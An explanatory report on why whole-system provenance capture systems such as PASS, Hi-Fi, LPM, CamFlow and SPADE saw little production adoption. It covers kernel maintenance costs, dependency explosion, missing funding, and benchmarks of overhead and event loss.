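# Why whole-system provenance capture saw little production adoption

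## What whole-system provenance capture does and what adoption would mean

In computing, provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it. Whole-system provenance capture produces this record for everything on a machine, without changes to applications or any action by their users. The operating system records which processes (running programs) read, wrote or started what, and software combines these records into a provenance graph. The graph's nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges show how one affected another.

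*Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) described PASS, an early system of this kind, which tracked the history of files. *Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) widened the aim to recording activity from the operating system's start to its shutdown, including activity that never reaches a file, such as a process that only opens network connections. Research groups have built many systems since, but few organisations are known to run one in their ordinary work.

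### A worked example

Suppose a user types two commands. One runs a downloader, which fetches a file of prices from a web server. The other runs a report program, which reads the prices and writes a report. The shell, the program that accepts typed commands, starts both.

| Time | Event | Edge added to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The shell starts the downloader | shell → downloader |
| 09:01 | The downloader receives data from the web server | connection → downloader |
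| 09:02 | The downloader writes prices.csv | downloader → prices.csv |
| 09:05 | The shell starts the report program | shell → report program |
| 09:06 | The report program reads prices.csv | prices.csv → report program |
| 09:07 | The report program writes report.pdf | report program → report.pdf |

Backward tracing starts from an effect and follows the edges to its causes. From report.pdf it leads to the report program, from there to prices.csv and the shell, then to the downloader, and finally to the connection with the web server. Anyone who doubts a figure in the report can therefore find out which server supplied it. Forward tracing goes from a cause to its effects. If the web server's owner announces that somebody tampered with the prices, a trace from the connection leads through the downloader, prices.csv and the report program to report.pdf, which the user should discard.

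A trace depends on when events happened as well as on the arrows in the graph. King, Mao and colleagues gave the rule in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*: a backward trace includes an event only if it affected an object before that object influenced the next one in the chain, and a forward trace includes only later events. If another program overwrites prices.csv at 10:00, it is not part of the history of a report finished at 09:07. Many systems build this rule into the graph by giving an object a new node, called a version, when its state changes. Without versions, a program that reads a file and then writes to it would appear as both the cause and the effect of that file.

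A real graph is far more crowded than the table. When Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues ran a one-line command that sorted file *a* into file *b*, PASS recorded the input file, the program, its command line, the system library it loaded, the user's environment settings, and the operating system version. They were baffled to find the program that attaches disks among the ancestors of their sorted files. The link was correct, because a standard library often reads the list of attached disks and that program writes the list, but it was useless to someone asking about a sorted file.

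### Dependency explosion

The example works because both programs do one job and exit. Suppose the downloader were instead a web browser that the user had left open all morning, and that it had received data over 200 connections by 09:02. The operating system can record the bytes going into the browser and the bytes it writes to prices.csv, but not which incoming bytes ended up in the file. PASS cautiously assumed, as most later systems do, that everything a process has read may have affected whatever it writes next. The price file therefore has 200 possible sources, only one of which is real.

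If the report program were an office suite that had opened thirty other documents, report.pdf would also be linked to all of those and to everything they were derived from. This growth of false links is called dependency explosion. It also makes forward tracing less useful, because every file the browser saves after 09:01 counts as a possible product of the tampered prices.

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu measured the effect in a staged attack. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails, one of which linked to a malicious program. The graph built from ordinary operating-system records had 354 edges and showed 225 connections through which the program might have arrived. Timing did not identify the source, because the connection closest to when the browser wrote the file was to Google. Lee and colleagues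 then split each long-running process into units, one for each pass through the loop that handles its requests or clicks. This reduced the graph to 23 edges, which included the right email and website.

They also examined 94 long-running Linux programs, from web servers to text editors, and found such a loop in every one. The remedy is therefore widely applicable, but the problem also arises in most of the software people leave running. The remedy also requires somebody to run each program in training sessions and then insert logging instructions into it, whereas the original attraction of whole-system capture was that it left applications unmodified.

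### Five layers

Producing a usable provenance graph takes several pieces of software working in series. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the CamQuery system, lists five layers: capture, collection, storage, query and analysis. Other researchers divide the sequence differently, but these five are enough to show where a deployment can go wrong.

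Capture means recording the events in or near the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary programs can reach a disk or a network only through requests to the kernel, called system calls, so a collector that monitors these calls can record what the downloader and the report program do without altering either. Linux already includes a facility for this, Linux Audit, which logs each system call that matches a rule set by the administrator.

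However, watching system calls leaves gaps. Pohly and colleagues pointed out that the kernel does not use system calls for its own actions, such as launching the interpreter that a script needs. They instead attached their collector to Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks, which are points deeper in the kernel where security code approves or refuses an operation just before it happens, whoever requested it. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Inam, Chen and colleagues, added that LSM hooks are active before the first ordinary process starts and Linux Audit is not, so only the hooks can give a whole-system record in the strict sense. But the hooks cannot reliably record attempts that the kernel refused at an earlier check.

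A newer facility, eBPF, lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel, which first checks them for safety. These programs can attach to system calls or LSM hooks without changes to the kernel's source code. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) judged eBPF the most promising way to capture provenance.

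Whatever the method, a small gap at this layer does disproportionate damage. If the collector misses the single event at 09:06, the backward trace from report.pdf finds only the report program and the shell that started it, and misses the web server. A spurious event adds an unrelated process to the trace.

Collection moves the records out of the kernel to wherever they are needed, usually through a memory buffer that the kernel fills and a separate program empties. That program also reads and writes, so recording its activity would generate new records without end. CamFlow, the system presented in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017), ignores the program for this reason. Speed is the larger worry. One file-handling benchmark in the CamQuery paper made 253,000 system calls a second. When the buffer fills faster than the program can empty it, the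 collector must either drop records or hold up the machine, and some security-focused designs refuse any operation they cannot record.

At the storage layer, software turns events into a graph and stores it. A file's history must be kept even after the file is deleted, because something that still matters may have been derived from it. PASS kept a file's history even after a program had overwritten the contents. The store also needs protection against intruders who want to erase their traces, and it needs access rules separate from those for the data. In an example from Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues, an employee may read their performance review but should not learn from its provenance which coworkers contributed.

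A query may be a simple lookup, such as finding every file that a given command produced. More often it retrieves all the ancestors or descendants of an item, and nobody can predict how many steps that will take or which parts of the store it will touch. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues said in 2006 that collecting provenance is pointless unless people can access it easily. In 2018, the CamQuery paper cited experience from an organisation with about 150 workstations where forensic queries took hours or days.

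In the analysis step, a person or a program decides what the answer means. The kernel records that a browser wrote a file, but not that the user had clicked a link in an email, which is what an investigator wants to know. Some links are accurate but misleading. King and colleagues noted that on a Unix machine the login program reads and writes a shared list of who is logged in, so every new session seems to descend from all the earlier ones. They filtered out such links with hand-written rules, which someone has to revise as the machine's software changes.

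### What the builders promised

The first use of whole-system provenance was reproducing results. One of the builders of PASS had spent hours before a deadline trying to fix a badly cropped figure when he stumbled on a sequence of conversions that worked. The figure's provenance contained the whole sequence, so he could automate it. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues reported that early users were most excited by this ability to turn trial and error into a script. Scientists need the same kind of record when they must show exactly which data, settings and software versions produced a published number.

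For compliance, a company would use the graph to show an auditor what had happened to regulated data. The CamQuery paper used American financial reporting law as its example. A company could label the programs it allows to handle its accounts, then check that every step between the original figures and the official filing carried the label. The CamFlow paper gave deletion requests as another use. When someone demands the erasure of their data under European law, the request also covers copies and extracts, which forward tracing would find.

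Forensics, the reconstruction of an attack after the fact, became the best-known use. Pohly and colleagues illustrated it with a hypothetical administrator, Alice, whose web server begins to make strange outgoing connections. She traces one of them backward to a compromised part of the server, then forward from there to the altered program file and everything it did. Intrusion detection is meant to alert Alice sooner. Software learns what the provenance graph looks like on a healthy machine and raises an alarm when its shape changes.

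Preventing data leaks is the most demanding use, because the system has to detect a leak before the data is sent. In the worked example, a company might mark prices.csv as confidential. An early design searched the graph for confidential ancestors each time a program tried to send something over the network, which took 21 milliseconds or more and became slower as the graph grew. CamQuery passes the mark along each edge as the edge forms, from prices.csv to the report program to report.pdf and on to any mail program that opens the report. When a program tries to send data, the system only has to check its mark. This check must run inside the kernel to block the message, since an ordinary program running the same analysis can only report the leak afterwards.

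These uses do not all need the same record. Alice needs everything, since she could not have known beforehand which process would matter, but a scientist who wants to repeat one calculation needs only that calculation's history. The CamFlow paper notes that many applications, once designed, need answers to only a fixed set of questions, so CamFlow lets users restrict capture to what those questions require. This weakens the case for recording a whole machine, because the better a customer can specify the question, the more likely it is that a narrower, cheaper log will answer it. The case for complete capture rests mainly on questions nobody has thought of yet, and the value of being able to answer them is hard to estimate in a budget.

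### Three levels of adoption

"Adoption" can mean three different levels of use. The lowest is a research installation, where the builders or their collaborators run a system on their own machines. The PASS group, for example, used PASS for its own work, and colleagues of the CamFlow group used CamFlow's graphs to look for weak points in a distributed storage system.

At the second level, security products apply provenance analysis to partial records. These products are mostly endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records selected events on a company's computers and raises alarms. Chittal (2026) showed that one can rebuild a whole-system graph from the records of commercial EDR products, though it contains even more false links than a graph from a dedicated collector. But according to *Are we there yet?* (2023), an industrial study of the subject, provenance-based techniques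 were not widely used in commercial EDR at that time.

At the third level, all five layers run continuously on machines that do an organisation's ordinary work, and someone consults the complete graph when a question comes up. The claim that whole-system provenance capture saw little adoption refers to this level. A vendor that links a few dozen kinds of event into a chain for an analyst uses the idea of the provenance graph but has not deployed whole-system capture.

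Researchers have repeatedly said that whole-system provenance capture has seen little adoption. In *Linux Provenance Modules* (2014), Bates, Butler and Moyer wrote that automated collection had "failed to win acceptance in mainstream operating systems", and they opened a poster, *The Case for Provenance as a First Class Citizen*, by asking where the provenance monitors were. The CamFlow paper said in 2017 that none of the earlier whole-system designs had been widely adopted. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt eight leading intrusion detection systems that work on provenance graphs and concluded that they were not viable for practical deployment. In August 2026, Houssel and colleagues still considered the capture methods unready for production. Of the eight provenance systems they surveyed, only SPADE still had active maintainers.

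These judgements may be biased, because several of these authors were presenting a replacement and so had a reason to describe earlier work as a failure. But some were writing about systems they had helped to build, and the verdict hardly changed in twelve years. The lack of maintainers is better evidence than anyone's opinion, since somebody usually maintains software that many organisations depend on.

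All of this concerns what is public. A bank or an intelligence agency that kept complete graphs of its machines would have little reason to publish the fact and good reason to hide it from attackers. Much of the code is open source, so an organisation could also maintain a private copy without telling anyone. The absence of published deployments is therefore weak evidence about private ones. Adoption at the third level is rare as far as outsiders can see, but that doesn't mean there is none.

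## What the builders of PASS, SPADE and CamFlow reported

The people who built a system know how long its upgrades took and why work on it stopped, while outsiders can only guess. For whole-system provenance capture, builders' accounts cover five systems: PASS, Hi-Fi, Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), CamFlow and SPADE. The first four put their own code inside the Linux kernel, and none of them still has active maintainers. SPADE mostly stayed out of the kernel and is still active, but there is little evidence that it was adopted more widely than the others.

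### PASS and its successor

Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues at Harvard University introduced PASS in 2006. They regarded provenance as metadata, like a file's size or date, and concluded that the storage system should manage it. Scientists who kept provenance at the time usually put it in a separate database, where it could become inconsistent with the files or get lost when somebody copied them or restored a backup. They argued that a file system that kept both together would avoid this without any work from users.

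PASS put a lot of code in the kernel. It collected events at the Virtual File System, the kernel layer that file operations pass through. It also ran its own database in the kernel, beside a new file system called PASTA, to keep each file and its history together. A similar project, the Lineage File System, handed its records to an ordinary program that wrote them to an outside database.

PASS's records helped explain some everyday puzzles. The sort command, for example, can give different results on the same file depending on a language setting in the user's environment. PASS kept these settings with each output, so the cause was easy to find. It also kept the options given to a compiler, which programmers often forget to write down when they build several versions of a program to compare their speed. But PASS had no access to the earlier history of a file that arrived from another computer,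 so its builders had it record where the file came from and a fingerprint of its contents, and let users add notes.

In 2009, *Layering in Provenance Systems*, by Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues, described a second version of PASS that let applications add information the kernel could not see. In one case, a research group at Iowa State University had run about 400 experiments on 60 specimens to study how vibration heats cracks. A Python script read all of the group's log files to decide which ones to use, then drew a plot. PASS on its own linked the plot to every log file, a small instance of dependency explosion. A modified Python environment recorded which documents the script had used, but not which files they came from. Combining the two records allowed a query to return only the files used for the plot.

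The builders did the same for a text-based web browser, the workflow program Kepler and files kept on network servers. Somebody now had to modify each application, which gave up some of what had made PASS attractive. The change also made PASS bigger. The second version had seven main components, including a new file system and separate parts to intercept system calls, remove duplicates and circular links, and track things with no file of their own, such as a browsing session.

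The PASS group used its own system. The Iowa researchers supplied a realistic problem, but they may not have run PASS in their daily work. *ProvMark* (2019), which presented a system for comparing provenance collectors, reported that nobody maintained PASS any longer.

### Hi-Fi and LPM

Hi-Fi, in 2012, attached to LSM hooks instead, which gave it a fuller record. But SELinux and AppArmor, which restrict what programs on a Linux machine may do, use the same hooks, and Hi-Fi could not run alongside either of them. Pasquier and colleagues pointed out that this left the monitored machine vulnerable. Few administrators would give up SELinux or AppArmor to get a fuller record.

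Bates, Butler, Moyer and a colleague built LPM, which avoided the conflict by duplicating the LSM framework. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021), LPM added 170 provenance hooks, one for each hook where LSM authorises an operation. SELinux could therefore stay on. LPM also did more to protect the record. It could use a security chip to check that nobody had altered the kernel, and it used cryptography to protect the provenance marks on network packets.

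The builders tried LPM on a typical web application. They modified the web server and put a program in front of the database to collect its queries, so they could trace a web page back to particular database entries and withhold sensitive ones. But they now had to maintain the second set of hooks separately from the originals. *ProvMark* reported in 2019 that LPM had absorbed Hi-Fi, was less portable than CamFlow, and also had no maintainers.

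### The four reasons of 2017

CamFlow began at the University of Cambridge in 2014. When Pasquier and colleagues presented its capture system in 2017, they gave four reasons why earlier systems had not been widely adopted. Some slowed the machine too much. Some worked only on long-outdated kernels and were hard to port to current ones. Some produced too much data, and some were designed for a single machine and had no good way to combine records from several.

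CamFlow's builders had set out to correct each of these faults, which is normal in a research paper but is a reason to check the list against the history of the systems it describes.

CamFlow's builders reported runtime overhead of the same order as the figures reported for PASS, Hi-Fi, LPM and SPADE. It was slightly lower in most cases, though the machines were too different for a fair comparison. If overhead had put people off PASS, CamFlow's figures gave them little reason to reconsider whole-system provenance capture.

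CamFlow did not reduce the volume of data when it recorded a whole machine, because it captured more detail than LPM. The volume fell when users limited capture to particular programs, files, users or network addresses, but they then no longer had a complete record.

The complaint that capture was limited to single systems fits the history least well. SPADE was designed for distributed computing from the start, and the second version of PASS followed files across network servers. CamFlow gave each network packet an identifier made from details such as the addresses, ports and sequence number. The sending and receiving machines could each compute this identifier separately, so software could later join their graphs.

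The complaint about outdated kernels has much better support, because it rests on an unusual admission by people about systems they had worked on themselves. Two of CamFlow's builders, evidently Margo Seltzer and Thomas Moyer, whose names appear on the earlier papers, had been deeply involved in PASS and LPM. They reported that both projects had struggled to keep up with new operating system releases and that the code was eventually declared unmaintainable, which in the case of PASS had been true "almost from day one".

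### Why kernel changes are expensive to keep

Linux developers change the kernel's internal functions and data structures between releases. A research group that modifies the kernel can keep its changes as a patch, which is a list of lines to insert or replace at particular places. Suppose a patch adds one line to the function that reads files, so that every read produces a provenance record, and developers split that function in two in the next release. The tool that applies the patch cannot find where to insert the line and reports a conflict. Someone then has to read the new code and decide where the line belongs.

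A patch conflict is visible, but a kernel change can also break capture without causing one. If the new release adds a second way of reading files and leaves the old function unchanged, the patch applies cleanly and the collector misses every read that uses the new route. To prevent this, somebody has to study what changed across the kernel, including in code the patch never touched. The group can't stay on the old release either, because it will eventually stop receiving security fixes, and then no careful organisation will run it.

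The more places a kernel patch touches, the more work it takes to port it to a newer kernel. Pasquier and colleagues compared each modified kernel with the standard one and counted 87 altered files for PASS and 74 for LPM. The second version of PASS, which included a move from Linux 2.4.29 to 2.6.23, took over two years and several dozen person-months. They estimated that about a third of the effort went on the change of kernel and the rest on new features and a redesign. That suggests the kernel change alone took roughly a year of one person's time. They also wrote that nobody had ever ported PASS or LPM to a newer kernel. This is a little too strong for PASS, given the move they had just described, but that move was part of a rewrite, and the PASS group never managed a simple upgrade.

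With LSM hooks, the kernel's own developers do most of this work, because the calls to security modules are already in the kernel's code. A provenance module only has to supply a function for the kernel to call. Developers who split the file-reading function must keep its hook working, because SELinux and AppArmor also depend on it. Most Linux distributions ship with a security module such as these, so Pasquier and colleagues considered it practically guaranteed that future kernels would support the hooks.

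CamFlow used the LSM hooks and ran its own function last, so that it would not record an operation that another module then refused. It used NetFilter, the kernel's facility for inspecting and filtering packets, for outgoing network packets because they had no suitable hook. It changed only nine existing kernel files, eight of which were header files, which mainly hold declarations that other files share. CamFlow was slightly larger than LPM, at about 2,400 lines against 2,300, but it changed the rest of the kernel in far fewer places.

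To show what this saved, Pasquier and colleagues went through ten kernel upgrades they had made between 21 November 2016 and 2 February 2017.

| Upgrade | Lines changed | Of these, CamFlow's own code | Lines in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 4.4.34 to 4.4.35 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Linux 4.4.38 to 4.9 | 1,194 | 17 | 8 |
| Linux 4.9.6 to 4.10 (test release) | 234 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven other upgrades | 0 | 0 | 0 |

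The step from Linux 4.4.38 to 4.9 is the important one, since most of the others were minor corrections to the same kernel. It changed 1,194 lines, but only 17 of them were in CamFlow's own code. Only 8 lines conflicted, all in the file that runs the LSM framework, which had itself changed. Pasquier and colleagues said they had maintained CamFlow across several major releases with a few hours of effort, whereas the builders of PASS and LPM put the effort of moving their systems at many person-months.

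This is convincing evidence that the design made upgrades much less work. However, it covers about ten weeks and one large upgrade, and the people who wrote the code did the upgrades themselves. It doesn't show whether anybody would still be doing them years later.

### What became of CamFlow

The builders wanted provenance capture to become part of mainline Linux, the official kernel from which distributions make their own versions. Developers who change something in mainline normally fix the other mainline code that relies on it, so the CamFlow group would no longer have had to update CamFlow for each new kernel release. Inclusion in mainline would also have made the collector easily available to anyone who used Linux. To this end, Pasquier and colleagues designed CamFlow to use existing kernel facilities wherever possible and duplicate none of them.

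In August 2026, Houssel and colleagues still listed CamFlow as dependent on a patched kernel. The project's papers and website contain no account of a formal proposal to the kernel's developers, so it is unclear whether the developers ever rejected one. But CamFlow's builders did describe two technical difficulties.

CamFlow attaches a small provenance record to each file, process and other object in the kernel, so each object's data structure needs a pointer to its record. Linux had such a pointer for security modules, but only one large module could use it, and on many machines that was SELinux. To run beside SELinux, CamFlow had to add its own pointer to some central data structures. Pasquier and colleagues admitted that this was the one place where they broke their rule of keeping the module self-contained. They expected the problem to go away because work was under way to let several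 large modules run together. Linux 5.1 changed how modules combine, and CamFlow's website explains how to set up the module under the new arrangement.

The other difficulty, which has been harder to fix, is that LSM hooks exist to check permissions, and the kernel does not need a permission check at every point where information moves. Researchers who analysed the paths through Linux 4.3 found hooks missing for some repeated network messages, for some uses of pipes (channels between two programs) and for when a program releases shared memory. Such gaps can be acceptable in a security module, but they can leave edges missing from a provenance graph.

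CamFlow's builders therefore wrote a second patch to add the missing hooks, and later versions of CamFlow use it. They were still updating it in November 2021, when they published *information-flow-patch* (2021) for Linux 5.15.4. According to Houssel and colleagues, only some of the proposed hooks have since entered Linux. The builders chose a more complete record over easier maintenance, and so took on some of the work that using LSM had avoided.

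Installing CamFlow therefore means starting the machine with a different kernel. CamFlow's website offers ready-made packages only for Fedora. Users of other distributions have to build the kernel themselves or run a virtual machine. An organisation that ran CamFlow's kernel on its servers would depend on a university group, or on its own kernel developers, for every urgent Linux security fix. It might also lose support from its usual kernel supplier.

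CamFlow's builders call it an academic project on its website and say that they lack the resources for extensive testing. In its code repository, they warn that the code is "neither feature complete nor stable". The website also describes CamFlow as actively maintained, but that statement is undated, and Houssel and colleagues found in 2026 that CamFlow was no longer actively maintained. To run it, they had to use Fedora 35, the only distribution that its patched kernel targeted.

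The claim that CamFlow was maintainable was largely right. The group was still publishing patches for new kernels five years after the upgrades in the table, which the PASS and LPM groups never came close to doing. Other researchers also made good use of CamFlow while it lasted. The website lists ten papers that apply it to problems such as intrusion detection and the handling of digital evidence, at least two of them by groups that included none of its builders. But all of this was research use. Although upkeep had become easy enough for a university group to manage for several years, organisations still did not adopt the system.

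### SPADE, which left the kernel alone

SPADE avoided most of the kernel problem. Its first version, from the research institute SRI, needed no changes to applications or the operating system. It combined events from a file system that ran as an ordinary program with process information that Linux already provides.

Unlike the other systems, SPADE also had a large outside project willing to try it. From late 2009, NIGHTINGALE, a collaboration of 15 universities and companies on speech technology, used SPADE experimentally. Its members were building parts of a shared set of tools that processed terabytes of data on hundreds of computers. Gehani (2022) recalled in *SPADE* that the builders expected the project to use the provenance of intermediate results to plan the next steps of a computation, but NIGHTINGALE relied on records that the applications produced themselves. The builders also expected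 wide use of a feature that certified where data had come from, since so many institutions were involved. The feature was not widely used, and they learned that the certificates were more detailed than many situations required.

NIGHTINGALE's members did use SPADE to find bottlenecks and to work out which code and data they had to include when they released a new version of the tools. This is only one project, described by SPADE's builders, but the account is more informative than most of what builders have written about adoption because the result contradicted what they expected. The software was available and its builders were on hand to adapt it, but for the main task they had in mind, a narrower record from the applications was enough.

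The experience led to a redesign in 2010, which separated collection from storage and querying. SPADE could now take events from many sources through small components called reporters. On Linux the usual source is Linux Audit, so kernel developers maintain the part that would otherwise break. This approach loses some detail. SPADE's *Collecting system wide provenance on Linux with Audit* explains that the reporter by default records when a program opens a file or makes a connection, but not each read and write, because logging those can create a lot of extra work. In the price report example, SPADE would record that the report program had opened prices.csv, but not when it read the contents. Users can switch on the fuller record, and an optional kernel module adds details about containers, the isolated environments in which many companies run their software.

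SPADE still has active maintainers, and *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-year effort, based on it, to track attacks across whole organisations. Yet the impact Gehani reported in a 2022 talk was modest: more than 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, over 250 academic citations, other research systems built with SPADE, and anecdotal reports that people used it when building and staging software. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations. Gehani listed no large deployment, although one would expect to hear of any in a talk about a project's impact.

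Upkeep therefore cannot be the whole explanation, or SPADE should have spread where PASS and LPM did not. Upkeep may still have limited adoption of the other systems, because SPADE has weaknesses of its own that could explain why it did not spread. Linux Audit handles heavy workloads badly, and Houssel and colleagues found that SPADE lost most events in their tests. An organisation could reasonably have rejected CamFlow because of its patched kernel and SPADE because of its incomplete record.

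### The missing owner

Builders are well placed to explain why their own projects stopped, but much less so to explain why nobody else adopted the software. These papers contain no record of people who looked at PASS briefly and decided against it, or of the many who never heard of it. Builders may also lean towards technical explanations, because the next system can fix a technical fault.

Their accounts also support another explanation, that nobody had a lasting reason to pay for the work. CamFlow relied on a British research grant at Cambridge, then an American one at Harvard, and later support from the University of British Columbia. SPADE's code repository acknowledges three grants from the US National Science Foundation. Research grants mostly pay for new results, and moving old code to a new kernel does not produce any. Gehani listed community use and changes to the design as competing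 concerns. Users want a stable format to build on, while researchers want to keep improving it. SPADE took part in an American military research programme whose shared data format went through 20 versions between 2015 and 2019.

Comparison with other collectors supports this explanation. LTTng, which records kernel events for debugging and performance work, dates from 2005 and runs as a separately built kernel module. Houssel and colleagues rated this the least portable way to capture events, because every kernel version needs its own adapted build. LTTng still has active maintainers despite this extra work. Several newer collectors are also actively maintained, and Houssel and colleagues noted that companies often back such projects. Heavy upkeep therefore doesn't end a project when the software is useful enough for someone to fund the work.

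Catching up with the kernel took the PASS group perhaps a person-year, which a bank or a cloud provider could easily have funded. But no company paid for whole-system provenance, because companies either did not know about the software, expected too little from it, or already met their needs with something narrower. The lack of an owner explains why the code decayed, but it may itself be a result of weak demand, and the builders had no way to separate the two explanations. Gehani did report one commercial customer for SPADE, the container security company AccuKnox, which licensed a streamlined and extended version.

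## Benchmarks of what capture costs and what it misses

CamFlow's developers attributed the poor adoption of earlier systems partly to runtime overhead, the percentage by which recording slows a program or raises its processor use. Running the same program with and without the collector measures this overhead. Pasquier and colleagues published such tests in 2017, with CamFlow set to record the whole machine.

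| Test | Without recording | With recording | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the Linux kernel | 433 s | 442 s | 2% |
| Postmark, which imitates a mail server's file handling | 71 s | 79 s | 11% |
| Redis, a database held in memory: remove an item from a list | 1,442,627 per second | 1,120,935 per second | 22% |
| Redis: add an item to a list | 998,077 per second | 961,849 per second | 4% |
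| Start a program | 287 µs | 296 µs | 3% |
| stat, a system call that looks up a file's details | 0.39 µs | 0.78 µs | 100% |

The percentages differ so much because CamFlow does a roughly fixed amount of work for each event, while programs differ in how often they cause events. Overhead is approximately the number of events times the time to record one, divided by the program's running time without CamFlow. Compiling is mostly computation, which CamFlow doesn't record, so the kernel build hardly slowed. The stat call takes 0.39 microseconds, and recording the three relations it creates takes about as long again. Recording the start of a program takes 9 microseconds, over twenty times as much, but the percentage overhead is smaller because starting a program is already slow.

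Real programs do more than call stat, so the 100% figure does not predict how a production server would perform. Newer technology can still add a large percentage to very short operations. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) reports that a file-access monitor's eBPF program added 61 to 432 nanoseconds to opening and closing a file, or 4.6% to 33% of the original time.

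Measured overhead also depends on what the test includes. The Redis baseline was a kernel that contained CamFlow but had it switched off, so those figures exclude any overhead from the idle code. Stamatogiannakis, Kazmi and colleagues (2016) noted in *Trade-offs in Automatic Provenance Capture* that, of two systems with reported overheads below 4%, one had not measured the overhead of storing the records and the other had reduced it by using an in-memory database.

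### Collectors that run outside the kernel

Most papers on a new collector compare it only with running no collector, and each paper uses its own choice of programs. In *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024) tried to run several collectors on the same tests. They found 45 candidates by reading the first 50 results of each of two Google Scholar searches and adding some general tracing tools that could serve as collectors.

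Grayson and colleagues could not obtain the source code of 11 of the 45 systems, even after writing to the authors. Five more, including CamFlow, Hi-Fi and LPM, needed a custom kernel, and others needed special hardware or did not run on Linux. Of the 15 that remained, they got nine working, failed with one, and ran out of time for five, among them SPADE. Four of the nine then failed on some of the test programs, which left five. These difficulties bear on adoption, since an ordinary administrator would probably have given up sooner.

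They ran every combination of collector and test program three times, in random order. The table gives the percentage increase in running time for some of the tests, and the geometric mean over all of them.

| Test | fsatrace | CARE | strace | rr | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAST, a search of genetic sequences | 0 | 2 | 2 | 93 | 8 |
| Compiling with gcc | 4 | 136 | 206 | 321 | 344 |
| Postmark | 2 | 231 | 650 | 259 | 1,733 |
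| Copying files | 37 | 641 | 380 | 232 | 5,791 |
| Average of all tests | 0 | 45 | 66 | 146 | 193 |

All except fsatrace rely on ptrace, a Linux facility that lets one program watch another. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues explained that this is slow because strace stops the watched program twice for every system call, once to read the request and once to read the result. When they used strace to supply SPADE with events, throughput in a test of communication through pipes fell from about 814,000 operations a second to about 14,000. Fsatrace avoids these stops by replacing functions in a library that most programs use, but it records only file operations, not which process started which, and a program can bypass it.

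Grayson and colleagues concluded that all the collectors they tested except fsatrace were too slow to leave on all the time. Users therefore have to remember to turn one on before a run they will later want to explain. This result does not extend to collectors inside the kernel, which do not have to stop a program twice per system call. rr, CARE and ReproZip also save enough to repeat a run, which is more than a provenance graph requires. For a scientist who mostly runs something like BLAST, several of these tools would already have been fast enough.

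### How events go missing

A collector loses events when the reader, the program that empties its buffer, cannot keep up. Suppose a busy machine produces 250,000 records a second, the reader can handle 100,000, and the buffer holds 1.5 million. The buffer fills in ten seconds. After that, the collector must discard 150,000 records a second, or 60%, unless it makes the machine wait. A bigger buffer helps with a short burst but only delays the loss under a sustained load.

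Log loss is the share of events that happened but are missing from the record. The more edges a trace follows, the more likely it is to be broken by log loss. In the worked example, the trace from report.pdf back to the web server follows four edges. If a collector lost 2% of events at random, all four edges would survive about 92% of the time. At 95% loss, all four would survive about six times in a million. Real losses are concentrated in busy periods, so traces through quiet periods would be more likely to survive than these figures suggest.

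*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) divides collectors by what they do when events arrive faster than they can process them. Linux Audit, LTTng and the monitoring tool Sysdig read events on a single thread and drop those it cannot handle. In the paper's tests, Sysdig dropped up to 90% of events. Other collectors take as much processor time as they need, which slowed applications by up to 59% on average. The paper puts CamFlow in this group because it was designed to add processing capacity as the flow of events grew. The paper's own system, NoDrop, makes each process use its own processor time to handle its own records. It lost no events and slowed applications by an average of 6.6%.

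In *eAudit* (2024), Sekar, Kimm and Aich tested whether CamFlow kept up. They used Postmark and a script that repeatedly runs a tiny program, because they knew exactly how many system calls each would make. On Postmark at normal speed, CamFlow lost about 66% of the file creations and deletions. The loss gradually shrank as they added pauses to the tests, but CamFlow recorded everything only after they had slowed the tests roughly tenfold. Until then, the program that reads CamFlow's buffer was using 100% of a processor. Linux Audit lost nothing in this experiment, but it made the tests take five to eight times as long.

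A collector that drops records avoids the work of formatting and storing them, so heavy loss can make it look fast. To measure overhead fairly, Sekar and colleagues added pauses to the tests until less than 10% of events were lost. On Postmark, CamFlow's reader then used 3.6 times as much processor time as the test program, an overhead of 362%. In a later comparison without the pauses, apparently on a newer computer, the overhead was 50%.

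They also measured CamFlow as its builders had, by timing Postmark. Their result roughly matched the builders' 2017 figure, although CamFlow was dropping most events at the time. Low overhead is therefore not evidence of a complete record, though this doesn't prove that CamFlow lost events in the 2017 tests, which ran on another machine. Running time can also fail to reflect the processor time the reader uses when a machine has idle processors, because the reader works alongside the test program without delaying it. On a server that is already using all its processors, the reader would compete with other programs for processor time.

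Some of this overhead may have come from the test set-up. Sekar and colleagues ran CamFlow in a virtual machine on a small computer and had every collector write its records as text, which takes more work than writing CamFlow's compact binary format. They were also presenting a competing system.

### eAudit

eAudit uses eBPF to record about 80 kinds of system call on an unmodified kernel. Sekar and colleagues first made the records smaller. Each record uses one byte for the event type and three for the low-order part of the timestamp. eAudit writes the high-order part separately, only when it changes, about every 16 milliseconds. Small numbers take one byte instead of eight. In the Postmark test, an average record took 17 bytes, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for Linux Audit.

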